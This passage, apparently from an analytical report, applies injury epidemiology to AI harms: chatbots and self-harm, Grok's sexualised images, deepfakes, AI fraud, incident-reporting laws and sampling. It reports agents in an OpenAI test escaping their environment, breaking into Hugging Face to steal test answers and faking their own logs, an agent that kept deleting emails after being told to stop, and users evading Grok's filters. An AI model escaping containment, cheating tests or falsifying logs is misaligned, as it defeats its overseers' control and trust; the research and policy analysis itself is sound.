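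Saying that a chatbot caused an injury can mean either that the injury would not have happened without a chatbot or that it would not have happened with a better one. The families in court mostly argue the second.

### Comparing people who were hurt with people who were not

Researchers usually study a rare injury with a *case-control study*. They find people with the injury (the cases) and similar people without it (the controls), then compare how many in each group were exposed to the suspected cause beforehand. Hurt and colleagues did something similar for motorcycle crashes.

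Suppose researchers study 200 young people whom hospitals have treated for self-harm and 200 others of the same age from the same towns. They ask whether each one had confided in a chatbot during the previous month. The numbers below are invented:

| Group | Cases who used a chatbot | Controls who used a chatbot | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 120 of 200 | 50 of 200 | 4.5 |
| Severely distressed beforehand | 112 of 160 | 14 of 20 | 1.0 |
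| Not severely distressed | 8 of 40 | 36 of 180 | 1.0 |

In this example, chatbots made no difference to self-harm, even though the top row shows that the odds of having used one are 4.5 times as high among the cases as among the controls. Among severely distressed people, 70 per cent of both cases and controls had used a chatbot, and among the rest, 20 per cent of both had. Distress led people both to confide in chatbots and to hurt themselves, and there were far more distressed people among the cases.

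Epidemiologists call this *confounding*, and distress is the most important confounder in this field. OpenAI's argument about Adam Raine's pre-existing risk factors is a claim of confounding in a single case.

Researchers can account for distress by choosing controls who were equally distressed, such as people who had called a crisis line but had not hurt themselves. But it is hard to decide when to measure distress. The Raines allege that ChatGPT made their son worse over several months. If that happens to other people too, some of the distress in the month before an injury is an effect of the chatbot, and adjusting for it will remove part of the chatbot's harm from the estimate. Researchers would need a measure of distress from before the person began confiding in the chatbot, such as earlier medical records.

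Memory is another weakness. A grieving family will search a dead teenager's phone, while a control may forget, or prefer not to mention, what he typed three weeks ago. Chat logs would avoid this problem if both groups agreed to share them. They would also let researchers ask the better question of whether, among people who told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, those who received bad replies were hurt more often. Severity could still confound the answer, because the most distressed users may well have the longest conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes work to keep the company's safeguards reliable in long conversations.

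### Comparing a person with himself

A *case-crossover study* removes some of these problems by using each person as his own control. Researchers compare what he did just before the injury with what he did at an earlier time when he wasn't injured, such as a week before. His upbringing, personality and long-term illnesses are the same on both days, so they can't explain a difference between the two days.

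Only people whose exposure differed between the two days affect the result. Imagine 100 people who harmed themselves. Forty had a long chatbot conversation in the day before the injury but not on the comparison day, 10 had one only on the comparison day, and the other 50 did the same on both:

odds ratio = exposed only before the injury / exposed only on the comparison day = 40 / 10 = 4

This design works best when exposure is intermittent and its effects are quick. It would suit the claim that a particular conversation led someone to self-harm that night, but it would be nearly useless for the claim that a chatbot gradually replaced someone's friends, because that person would have been talking to it just as much the week before.

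It also doesn't control for distress that changes from week to week. People in a worsening crisis are likely to spend more time with a chatbot whether it is harming them, helping them or having no effect. Adam Raine's rising use in early 2025 would produce a strong association in a study like this whether his parents' account or OpenAI's is correct.

Researchers can check this by looking at something else that a crisis would increase but that nobody suspects of causing harm, such as late-night music streaming. If the odds ratio for streaming is also 4, the chatbot result probably reflects the crisis. If it is close to 1, the evidence against the chatbot is stronger but still not proof, since a person in crisis may turn to conversation more than to music.

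### Comparing versions of the chatbot

Product changes offer a way to avoid the confounder, because a company usually changes its model for all users at once, regardless of how they feel. OpenAI made at least three relevant changes between August and October 2025. In August, it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default. In September, it began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). In October, it updated GPT-5.

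If similar people use two versions in similar ways and one version leads to more injuries, the difference is due to design. This holds even if every one of those users broke OpenAI's rules, since the amount of misuse is the same on both sides. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 distressed users were injured each month with the old version and 8 with the new one. The old design would then have an attributable fraction of 20 per cent compared with the new:

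(10 − 8) / 10 = 20%

That is a minimum for the effect of design as a whole, because comparing the two versions would not reveal the effect of features they share, such as a long memory or a friendly manner.

OpenAI's clinicians found 52 per cent fewer undesired replies from GPT-5. This is good evidence that design affects what a distressed person reads, because the user's behaviour was held roughly constant. It does not establish whether fewer people were hurt.

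A before-and-after comparison would not be enough to find out, since self-harm can also change with the school year or the news. It would be better if the company introduced a change to randomly chosen accounts first, as software companies often do, and researchers compared those accounts with the ones still waiting. They should compare people by the version they were offered, not the one they used, because some users can choose an older model and the most attached may do so. Keeping people on a version known to be worse would be unethical, but a staggered release need not make anyone wait long for an improvement.

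To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 10 injuries per 100,000 to 8, the study would need about 3.5 million distressed users in each group. OpenAI may be one of the few organisations that could run it, since it estimates that more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent in ChatGPT. OpenAI would also need hospital or death records, which it does not normally have, and a way, acceptable to users, of linking those records to their accounts.

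OpenAI could test part of the Raines' case without any health records. The family's lawyers link a tenfold increase in the teenage son's messages about self-harm to an alleged change in ChatGPT's instructions on 12 February 2025. OpenAI has records for millions of other accounts. If such messages also jumped just after that date in many accounts whose owners had been using ChatGPT steadily, the new instructions would be a likely cause. If they did not, the timing in his case was probably a coincidence, although older features of the design could still have contributed to his death.

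## Sexual deepfakes and scams: harms that someone intends

The misuse view is most convincing when someone intends the harm. Making a fake nude of a classmate or emptying a pensioner's bank account is deliberate, so it seems natural to blame the culprit rather than the tool.

Injury statisticians avoid this choice by giving each injury two codes, one for intent (unintentional, self-inflicted, assault or undetermined) and one for mechanism, such as a firearm, a fall or a poison. If a robber shoots a man dead, the death is recorded as both a homicide and a firearm death.

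The second code is useful because a government can sometimes change the mechanism even when it can't change what people intend. In the 1960s and 1970s, Britain replaced poisonous coal gas with natural gas in homes. Suicides by gas almost disappeared, and total suicides in England and Wales fell by about a third, so evidently many people did not turn to another method.

A similar table for AI incidents might look like this, with illustrative examples:

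| What the AI system did | Somebody meant the harm | Nobody meant it | Intent unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made a fake image, voice or video | A man has a chatbot undress a colleague's photo | A user asks for a new background and gets a sexualised picture | A voter shares a fake speech that he may have believed |
| Wrote text | A swindler has a chatbot write to his victims | A lawyer files a brief that cites invented cases | A website publishes false medical advice, perhaps knowingly |
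| Identified, scored or scheduled people | A stalker finds a woman's name from her photo | Police arrest the wrong man after a false match | Scheduling software leaves staff short of hours |
| Unknown | A boy makes a fake nude with "an AI app" | A shop blames "an algorithm" for overcharging | A fake photo spreads and nobody knows who made it, or how |

The columns show how much of the harm someone intended, and the rows show which products were involved. The 48 incidents that Hoffmann could not divide between misuse and harm by design would go in the bottom left cell, since only the product was in doubt. But the columns need a rule for borderline cases. For example, a teenager who joins a craze for editing photos to put strangers in bikinis means to make the picture but may not think of it as harm.

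### Grok's images, before and after

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Anyone on X can tag Grok in a public conversation, and it replies there. In December 2025 xAI added image editing to Grok, and users began replying to women's photos, asking Grok to put them in bikinis or remove their clothes. Grok posted the results in the same thread.

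Someone who wanted a sexual fake of a real person previously had to find a tool, upload a photo, generate the image in private and then post it somewhere. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that Grok reduced these four steps to one.

The episode is close to a natural experiment, because the product changed several times within weeks while many of the same people were using it. Several groups counted the images. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) took totals from a company that collects posts on X and used two AI models to look for sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, drew a random sample. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected images for AI Forensics, a European organisation that gave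 a later figure in its policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). Fontana and colleagues come last in the table because they started in February. They used ten accounts to check Grok's public replies at random times of day.

| Dates | Counted by | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–30 December | Conger and colleagues | All images Grok posted | 311,762 images of any kind |
| 25 December–1 January | Bouchaud | 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
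| 29 December–8 January | CCDH | 20,000 images | 65% sexualised |
| 31 December–8 January | Conger and colleagues | All images Grok posted | 4.4 million images of any kind |
| 1–7 January | Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |
| 13–14 January | AI Forensics | Size not given | Under 10% showed people in minimal clothing |
| 19 February–27 March | Fontana and colleagues | 50,041 conversations with images | In 3%, a user asked for a sexual image of a real person and got one |

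The Times's percentage implies at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over the nine-day peak, or 200,000 a day. That is in line with a separate count by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day in early January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). CCDH's estimate of 3 million over eleven days is higher partly because it included men and children.

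With samples this large, chance affects the estimates much less than definitions do. CCDH counted any picture of someone in swimwear as sexualised and did not establish whether the person had agreed. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, still calls around 3 million images non-consensual. It covers them all in one entry, so a count of entries would give them the same weight as an entry about one forged voice. CCDH's estimate for children is less exact because it scaled up 101 images to 23,000. Chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000.

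### What the rise and fall show

Grok's output rose 14-fold after 31 December, the day Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Image editing was already available by then, so publicity probably explains most of the jump. Measuring the editing feature's own effect would require a comparable count from before it was introduced, and nobody appears to have published one.

Before Grok, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes was Mr. Deepfakes, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok posted about forty times as many sexualised images of women in nine days. A video takes more work than a picture, but this rough comparison suggests that many people who would not look for a specialist forum would make such images if it took one public reply.

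The fall in revealing images is better evidence about the product. On 8 or 9 January (sources differ on the date), X limited Grok's image generation on its platform to paying users. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. According to AI Forensics, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to under 10 per cent, and paying users had made only 22 per cent of images before the paywall.

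If paying users kept making images at the same rate and nobody else subscribed, there would be 22 images after the paywall for every 100 before it. The number showing people in minimal clothing would fall from about 50 to at most about 2, a drop of 96 per cent. The paywall alone would have cut that number from 50 to 11, and the change in what Grok produced would have cut it from 11 to 2.

Part of the fall may have come from users asking for fewer sexual images. The craze could have been fading anyway, and investigations in several countries may have deterred some people. The low figure from AI Forensics dates from 13 and 14 January, so the share had dropped by the time X announced its new rules. Either X had started filtering earlier or requests had already declined. The best test would be to compare the percentage of sexual requests that Grok refused in each period, but nobody seems to have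 published those figures.

But many users clearly still wanted the images. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* cites a June WIRED report that the new filters seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and that users were complaining about the loss on Reddit and deepfake forums.

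The 3 per cent that Fontana and colleagues found in February and March is not comparable with the earlier figures. They counted only conversations in which a user had explicitly asked for a sexual image of a real person and Grok had complied, whereas Bouchaud counted anyone in minimal clothing. A language model flagged 2,643 conversations, and one person confirmed 1,526 of them. Another 1,436 conversations had images the model could no longer retrieve, some of which X may have removed for being abusive. If all 1,436 were abusive, the rate would be just under 6 per cent.

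Even so, some users still got through, and a minority of them accounted for most of the confirmed cases. Of the 839 users involved, 170 had more than one confirmed case and accounted for 56 per cent of the total. Nine users accounted for a fifth. Many users asked for changes that look harmless out of context, such as opening two shirt buttons or copying a costume from another picture. A filter that looks for words like "undress" would miss these requests. A few people will work to get round a safeguard that stops most others, as a Tesla owner does by jamming an orange into the steering wheel.

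The fall on X probably overstates the fall in total abuse. The January restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, and AI Forensics found that Grok could still make sexual images of people there on 20 January. Indicator reports that Telegram users were trading tips for making sexual deepfakes, and that one complained that people using Grok under girls' posts would spoil it for everyone else. Britain could check whether people had switched from gas to other methods because it counted all suicides, but nobody can count all the fakes that people make in private.

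Still, the evidence supports both sides of the original argument. Almost none of these images would exist if users had not asked for them, and most would not have appeared on X in January if Grok had refused or had been harder to access. Intent and design could therefore each have an attributable fraction close to 100 per cent.

### xAI, the regulators and the new ban

Musk put the responsibility on users. On 3 January he wrote that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". xAI's terms also make users responsible for what Grok produces. Musk at first defended users' freedom to generate whatever the law allowed, according to Social Media Today, and xAI added restrictions to Grok after several governments threatened bans.

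AI Forensics called the episode foreseeable misuse, because users needed no tricks and Grok did what they plainly asked. The case for foreseeability is stronger here than for Autopilot or ChatGPT, because xAI had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's website in August 2025, and requests to undress people on X grew throughout December. It is debatable whether all of this was misuse, since the company's written rules forbid abusive activity but its owner was advertising bikini pictures of himself.

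Regulators mostly pursued the company. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, followed by Ofcom, the British media regulator, and California's attorney general. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. Ofcom welcomed X's restrictions but kept its investigation open, TechSpot reported. The European Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to reduce risks from both their design and how people use them.

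The European Union has since gone further. Its AI Act has banned AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Legislators evidently did not think these harms had to be left to the criminal law just because the culprit is obvious.

It is too early to know whether the ban works. Fontana and colleagues cite a study by Cuevas and Ribeiro, who found that a new American regulation on such images did not reduce activity on three forums where people made the images. Those forums attract committed users, who may be harder to deter than the people who joined in on X.

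### Did face-swapping software start an epidemic?

xAI could change Grok for everybody at once. No company can do that with open-source deepfake programs, which anyone can copy and run. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* applies its outbreak phases, which it had tested on self-driving cars, to deepfakes as well, using 296 incidents from the AIID between March 2017 and September 2025.

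The raw count stayed near zero until the end of 2022, then surged in 2023. After adjusting it, the researchers put the turning point earlier, in March 2022, and concluded that deepfakes had been "endemic" for the next 43 months. They noted that the break coincided with the "mainstream release" of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion.

The date is wrong for Roop. Its developer created the public repository on 28 May 2023, fourteen months after the supposed break, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The paper's appendix also describes Roop as the tool that set off a viral explosion in 2023. That leaves FaceFusion, and the release of one program would be weak evidence for a date that changes in the researchers' own checks. Different settings put the main break in September 2021 or February 2022, and dividing the same data more finely puts the jump in January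 2023.

The adjustment is the weakest part. To estimate how many people could make deepfakes, the researchers used stars, which are a kind of bookmark on the code-sharing website GitHub. They added up the stars of eight deepfake programs, halving each star's weight every two years. Their model predicted each month's incidents from this weighted total, Google searches for "deepfake" and a curved time trend. They call the gap between the actual and predicted counts excess risk.

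GitHub stars are a poor measure of use, because someone can star a program without running it, and most people who use a commercial app have no reason to visit GitHub. The millions of images Grok generated in January 2026 would barely have changed the index. The researchers also rescaled the index to run from 10 to 100, which seems to cap the growth in exposure at tenfold. If the number of people able to make deepfakes grew a hundredfold, much of that growth would appear in the model as rising danger.

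The time trend causes a further problem because the model already includes a curve for incidents over time, so the gap measures how far incidents depart from that curve, not how dangerous deepfakes are. In the finer division of the data, February to September 2025 had the most incidents, 13.2 a month, but an adjusted risk close to the long-run average. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the risk had returned to normal or stars had just grown faster than incidents, which undermines their claim that there was no recovery.

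They also report that a change in TikTok's rules in August 2020 sharply reduced the risk, and infer that action by platforms works. But the AIID was then recording about 0.2 or 0.3 deepfake incidents a month. At that rate, the three months before the change and the three months after it would together contain one or two incidents, far too few to judge a policy.

Even without a proxy, the AIID clearly shows many more deepfakes recorded from 2023 onwards. But GitHub stars can't establish a turning point in March 2022 or a permanent change in risk. The study's contrast between deepfakes and robotaxis is a better argument. A regulator can contact a robotaxi company, but nobody can recall software that strangers have copied thousands of times. Design may therefore be as much a cause of a fake made on a private computer as of one made on X, but it is much harder to change once the software has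 been copied.

### Attackers who declare nothing

Claims about AI fraud can spread widely on little evidence. In early 2026, a post on the AIID's blog said that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure intentional harms with SORT, the format they had used for chatbots and self-harm, and concluded that two were unclassifiable. One was AI-enabled cyberattacks on financial firms with at least 1,000 employees. The telecoms company Verizon collected records of 117 data breaches at such firms in the year to October 2024 and 50 in the year after. For financial firms of all sizes, breaches rose from 927 to 1,300, but about 70 per cent of these were at firms of unknown size, so harm to large firms may have risen or fallen. No source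 recorded which attacks used AI, so the researchers assumed that nearly all sophisticated ones did.

The number of attempts is even harder to find. Attackers don't report their failures, and firms that repel an attack usually deal with it privately. At large financial firms, about 87 per cent of recorded incidents were breaches in the first year and 96 per cent in the second. If a bank stops 999 attacks and loses data in the thousandth, the records may include only the one that succeeded.

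The other unclassifiable harm was investment scams that use deepfakes. Mengesha and colleagues quote figures from the FBI's complaint centre, which received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. Reported losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. The FBI's 2025 report was the first with a section on AI. About 4,400 of that year's investment fraud complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million.

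Those are 6 per cent of the complaints and 7 per cent of the losses, but a victim can mention AI only if he noticed it. The FBI also associates one kind of investment fraud, in which swindlers lure people into fake cryptocurrency schemes, with AI-generated media. That kind made up 85 per cent of the complaints. The possible counts for 2025 are therefore very far apart:

| What to count as an AI investment scam in 2025 | Number |
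|---|---|
| Matching incidents in the AIID | 21 |
| FBI complaints that mention AI | about 4,400 |
| All FBI complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud | about 62,000 |
| The same, scaled up for victims who did not complain | about 1.24 million |

For the last row, Mengesha and colleagues multiplied the number of complaints by about 20 to account for victims who did not complain. Anderson, in a study published by the US Federal Trade Commission in 2021, had found that only 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about businesses.

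That step is doubtful because Anderson's figure comes from surveys between 2005 and 2017 about consumer fraud in general, much of which presumably involved modest sums. The average cryptocurrency complaint in 2025 involved about $117,000, and people who lose that much are probably more likely to report it. If all 1.24 million supposed victims had lost the average amount, the total would be about $145 billion. Either there were far fewer victims or those who didn't report lost much less. However, some of Anderson's 4.8 per cent complained to bodies other than the FBI, which would make the multiplier too small.

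If the share of victims who complain stayed the same, complaints would still show the trend in fraud, as with news reports. But complaints rose by half between 2024 and 2025, and a rise in the complaint rate from 4.8 to 7.2 per cent would produce that increase without any more fraud. News stories about deepfakes, or a new box on a complaint form, might encourage more victims to complain.

The choice of denominator can also reverse the conclusion. The number of American adults online has been stable at about 249 million, so if the number of victims rose by half, the risk per person also rose by half. But if scammers also made four times as many attempts, the risk per attempt fell by more than 60 per cent. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that attempts are growing faster than losses, which would mean that people are getting better at spotting scams. Their evidence comes from cybersecurity organisations'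 reports about deepfakes in general, and they rightly do not draw a conclusion.

A victim survey could fill several of these gaps. Researchers would ask a random sample of adults whether anyone had tried to defraud them in the past year, whether they had lost money and whether they had complained. They could then estimate attempts, losses and a current complaint rate for the same population. Respondents would not report attempts they never recognised as fraud, and many could not say whether the celebrity in an advertisement was synthetic. Researchers would need the advertisement itself to find out, and the platform that sold the space may still have it.

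## Reporting laws: what official data will and will not show

AI companies and platforms hold much of the evidence about what caused a harm, and governments have begun to make them hand some of it over. The European Union, California and New York all have laws that require companies to report certain AI incidents to officials. These reports won't depend on what journalists notice, so they avoid one of the AIID's main weaknesses. But legislators wrote the laws mainly to warn officials of serious dangers, so the reports are a poor way to find out where AI harm in general comes from.

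### Who must report, and what

The EU's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. Under Article 55, companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, report to the EU's AI Office. Under Article 73, reports about "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses benefit claims, go to national authorities. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine the two sets of reports or publish them. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

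The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

California's law, SB 53, is much narrower. It applies only to developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

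- Someone steals, alters or gets into a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. This means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident in which a model helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime without human oversight, or escaped control.
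- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, and so does a law in Illinois. The table compares the duties:

| | EU, general-purpose models | EU, high-risk systems | California | New York |
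|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers | Providers and deployers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Applies from | August 2025 | December 2027 or later | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline | Without undue delay | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Facts about cause | Likely cause, then a fuller analysis | Likely cause, then a fuller analysis | Only a short description | Only a short description |
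| What the public sees | No duty to publish | No duty to publish | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 | Annual reports from 2028 |

The last entry comes from an online encyclopedia article, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. In California and New York, members of the public may also report incidents, but only developers are required to do so.

Few of the harms in the earlier cases would count in either state. Adam Raine's case involved one death, and his parents do not allege that OpenAI lost control of the model. Grok's sexualised images did not in themselves cause physical injury. The software that cut care hours in Arkansas was not a frontier model. The EU's definition might cover all three cases if they happened in the EU, because it includes indirect harm and breaches of fundamental rights.

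### An incident that did not qualify

In summer 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, in a closed environment. Software agents built on the models found a previously unknown flaw, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack.

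At a hearing in August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why it might not. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm on the scale described above, and nobody was hurt. The fourth requires deception, a setting other than a test meant to provoke it, and a materially higher risk of catastrophe, all of which were debatable in this case.

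They also point out that the reporting rule is circular. The developer has to report only if its model deceived it, but an official often can't tell whether that happened until someone has investigated. OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI also let in outside investigators, but they could examine only 18 days of activity, even though the company had noticed something irregular in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, which anyone coding the incident for cause would want to know.

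No report filed under California's SB 53 appears to be public. The chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said at an August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The state's first yearly summary is due from January 2027.

### Judging the laws as surveillance

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes guidelines that public health officials use to decide whether a surveillance system is worth running. Four of the criteria matter most here.

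*Sensitivity* is the share of real events that a reporting system picks up. It can be high: *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that the US aviation regulator receives reports of 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most of those reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. For AI, nobody can yet calculate sensitivity even for events that qualify for reporting. In California and New York, the share of all AI harm that gets reported must be tiny.

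*Representativeness* is how closely the reported events resemble all events. Reports under the state laws will be unrepresentative because the laws leave out most companies and most harms. Neither the maker of a small face-swapping app nor a police force that arrests the wrong person will have to file a report. EU reports will be more representative once Article 73 applies, because it also covers organisations that use high-risk systems.

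*Data quality* means that records are complete and correct. California requires an incident report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether the developer was using the model internally. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same four facts for New York. A developer may explain the cause in its statement, but it doesn't have to.

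The European Commission's template includes the questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", but the definitive answer can come later, in a final report. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, the template's questions about who was affected focus on users. This is a serious gap for misuse, where the victim is often someone else. A voluntary OECD framework is better designed for coding incidents because it separates direct causes from contributing factors and has categories for overreliance, intentional misuse and human error.

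The laws do best on *timeliness*. They set deadlines of days, while news reports took four years to bring the Taiwanese romance scam into the AIID. But California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so slow detection can still delay a report. Outsiders will wait much longer because both states exempt the reports from their public records laws. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes this exemption for New York, where the reporting portal opened in November.

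The CDC's guidelines call for evaluating a surveillance system against its purpose, so the low marks for representativeness are a little unfair. California's legislators wanted prompt warning of threats to public safety, which a system can provide without collecting a representative sample. But the yearly totals will mislead anyone who treats them as representative of AI harm.

### Why the gravest events give the wrong shares

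Even if companies reported every qualifying incident and coded its cause correctly, the share attributed to each cause would not apply to less serious harms, because some causes are much more likely than others to produce a disaster. NHTSA estimated that alcohol was involved in 39 per cent of fatal American road crashes in 2005, but in only 7 per cent of all crashes. Applying the fatal-crash figure to non-fatal crashes would overstate alcohol's involvement more than fivefold.

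Official data could overstate some causes of AI harm and understate others. A criminal who uses a model to attack a power grid might cause a reportable disaster, which would make malicious misuse look dominant. The data could also miss the harm from a thousand welfare offices misusing a scoring system, because they might never cause a reportable disaster.

The number of reported incidents will also be small. Suppose California's summary covered three incidents and two were malicious. The malicious share would be 67 per cent, but if those three were a random sample of a larger set of such incidents, the share in that set could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 99 per cent. With so few incidents, officials might also have to omit details of the cause to keep the companies anonymous.

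Official reports could still help correct the news-based databases. An authority could publish the share of its reported incidents that are also in the AIID, ideally broken down by cause, without revealing any company's secrets.

### Sampling instead of collecting everything

Injury researchers can also get representative data by drawing a sample. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission runs the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), which collects records from about 100 hospital emergency departments. The commission chose them at random from all American hospitals with emergency departments, after grouping the hospitals by size and putting children's hospitals in a separate group. Coders read the records and note the injury, the patient's age, any product involved and a short description of what happened.

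Each record then gets a weight, which is roughly one divided by its hospital's chance of selection. Adding up the weights gives a national estimate. In this simplified example, the numbers are invented:

| Hospitals | Chance of selection | Records of ladder injuries | Weight | National estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 in 100 | 30 | 100 | 3,000 |
| Large | 1 in 25 | 60 | 25 | 1,500 |

Large hospitals supplied two-thirds of the records but treated only a third of the injuries. The commission knows each hospital's chance of being selected, so it can weight the records to correct for this. Newspaper stories about AI can't be weighted the same way because nobody knows how likely an incident is to be covered.

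NEISS misses people who never go to an emergency department. It records that a ladder was involved in an injury, but not whether the ladder was faulty, so the commission's investigators follow up selected cases in more depth to learn about causes. Combining basic records with selected investigations would suit AI well, because investigating every incident would be far too expensive.

### What could serve as the hospital

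The emergency department works because people go there when they are hurt, whatever hurt them. An equivalent for AI would have to be a place where people take a problem whether or not they suspect AI. No single place sees every kind of harm, so researchers would need several:

| Place to sample | Harms it sees | Question to add | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts and tribunals | Wrong decisions about benefits or visas | Did software influence the decision? | People who never appeal |
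| Banks' fraud desks | Scams | Is there a copy of the voice, video or messages? | Victims who don't tell their bank |
| Clinics and crisis lines | Self-harm, delusions, harm from bad medical advice | Had the patient discussed this with a chatbot? | People who don't seek help |
| AI companies' support logs | Lost data, unwanted actions | Which version and tools was the user running? | Victims who aren't users |

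Staff would have to ask about chatbot use in every sampled case. If a nurse asked only the patients who seemed likely to use chatbots, the sample would reflect her assumptions about who uses them.

Support logs are the easiest to sample but the least independent, since the company controls them. They should include complaints as well as automatic alerts. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38 per cent of the incidents.

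A sample of a few thousand cases can be useful. Suppose researchers drew 4,000 fraud cases at random and found that one in ten involved AI. They could use those 400 AI cases to estimate how often a bank's weak checks had contributed, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. A sample of 400 frauds would contain only about 40 AI cases, and the margin would be about 15 points. Drawing many cases from the same few banks would widen both margins, because cases from the same bank tend to be similar.

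The result would be separate estimates for fraud, self-harm and benefit decisions, each showing the shares of harm from design, deployment and misuse. There is no obvious way to add a stolen pension to a wrongly refused visa. But a bank regulator needs the shares for fraud, and would gain little from an average across all AI harm.

### The facts a coder would need

Once researchers have a sample of cases, they still need enough evidence to code each one. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, sets out what that evidence would be for software agents. The paper separates system factors from contextual ones and has a third category, cognitive errors, which are visible failures in how an agent handled a task. The agent may have overlooked something, misunderstood it, chosen badly or carried out a sound plan incorrectly.

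A cognitive error is the factor closest to the harm, but system or contextual factors usually contribute to the error. A coder who could record only one cause would tend to pick the cognitive error, much as NHTSA's investigators picked the driver's last mistake.

Investigators need three kinds of information to find the factors behind the error. *Activity logs* record the inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, including any written reasoning. *System documentation* covers the exact version, how the developer trained it and any recent changes. *Tool information* covers the agent's permissions, any errors that occurred and what the agent could reach, such as a browser or an email account. Ezell and colleagues recommend that every report include the less sensitive facts and that companies keep the rest for investigators.

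How soon an incident is reported matters because companies delete logs. When the paper appeared in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some business customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. California's 15-day reporting deadline falls within those 30 days, but if a journalist hears of a case three months later, the logs will usually be gone.

Logs can also be inaccurate. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, so a reliable record has to be kept where the agent can't change it. Even complete records may not be enough to identify the cause. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI had all the documentation but could only suggest that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined to cause the problem.

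### An agent that would not stop

Incident 1542 in the AIID concerns an AI agent that reportedly tried to delete emails despite commands to stop. It sounds like a clear design failure, since an agent ought to stop when told to. But several different faults could produce the same story:

| Possible explanation | Type of cause | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The command waited in a queue and never reached the model | Design | Timed logs from the surrounding software |
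| The model received the command but put its original task first | Design | The model's inputs, reasoning and actions |
| The email program went on deleting after the agent had stopped | Design of the tool or its connection | The email program's own log |
| The user had told it to clear the inbox, in vague terms | Deployment, or careless misuse if the maker had warned against this | The original instructions |
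| The agent had permission to delete when it needed only to read | Deployment, and design if this was the default | Permissions and default settings |
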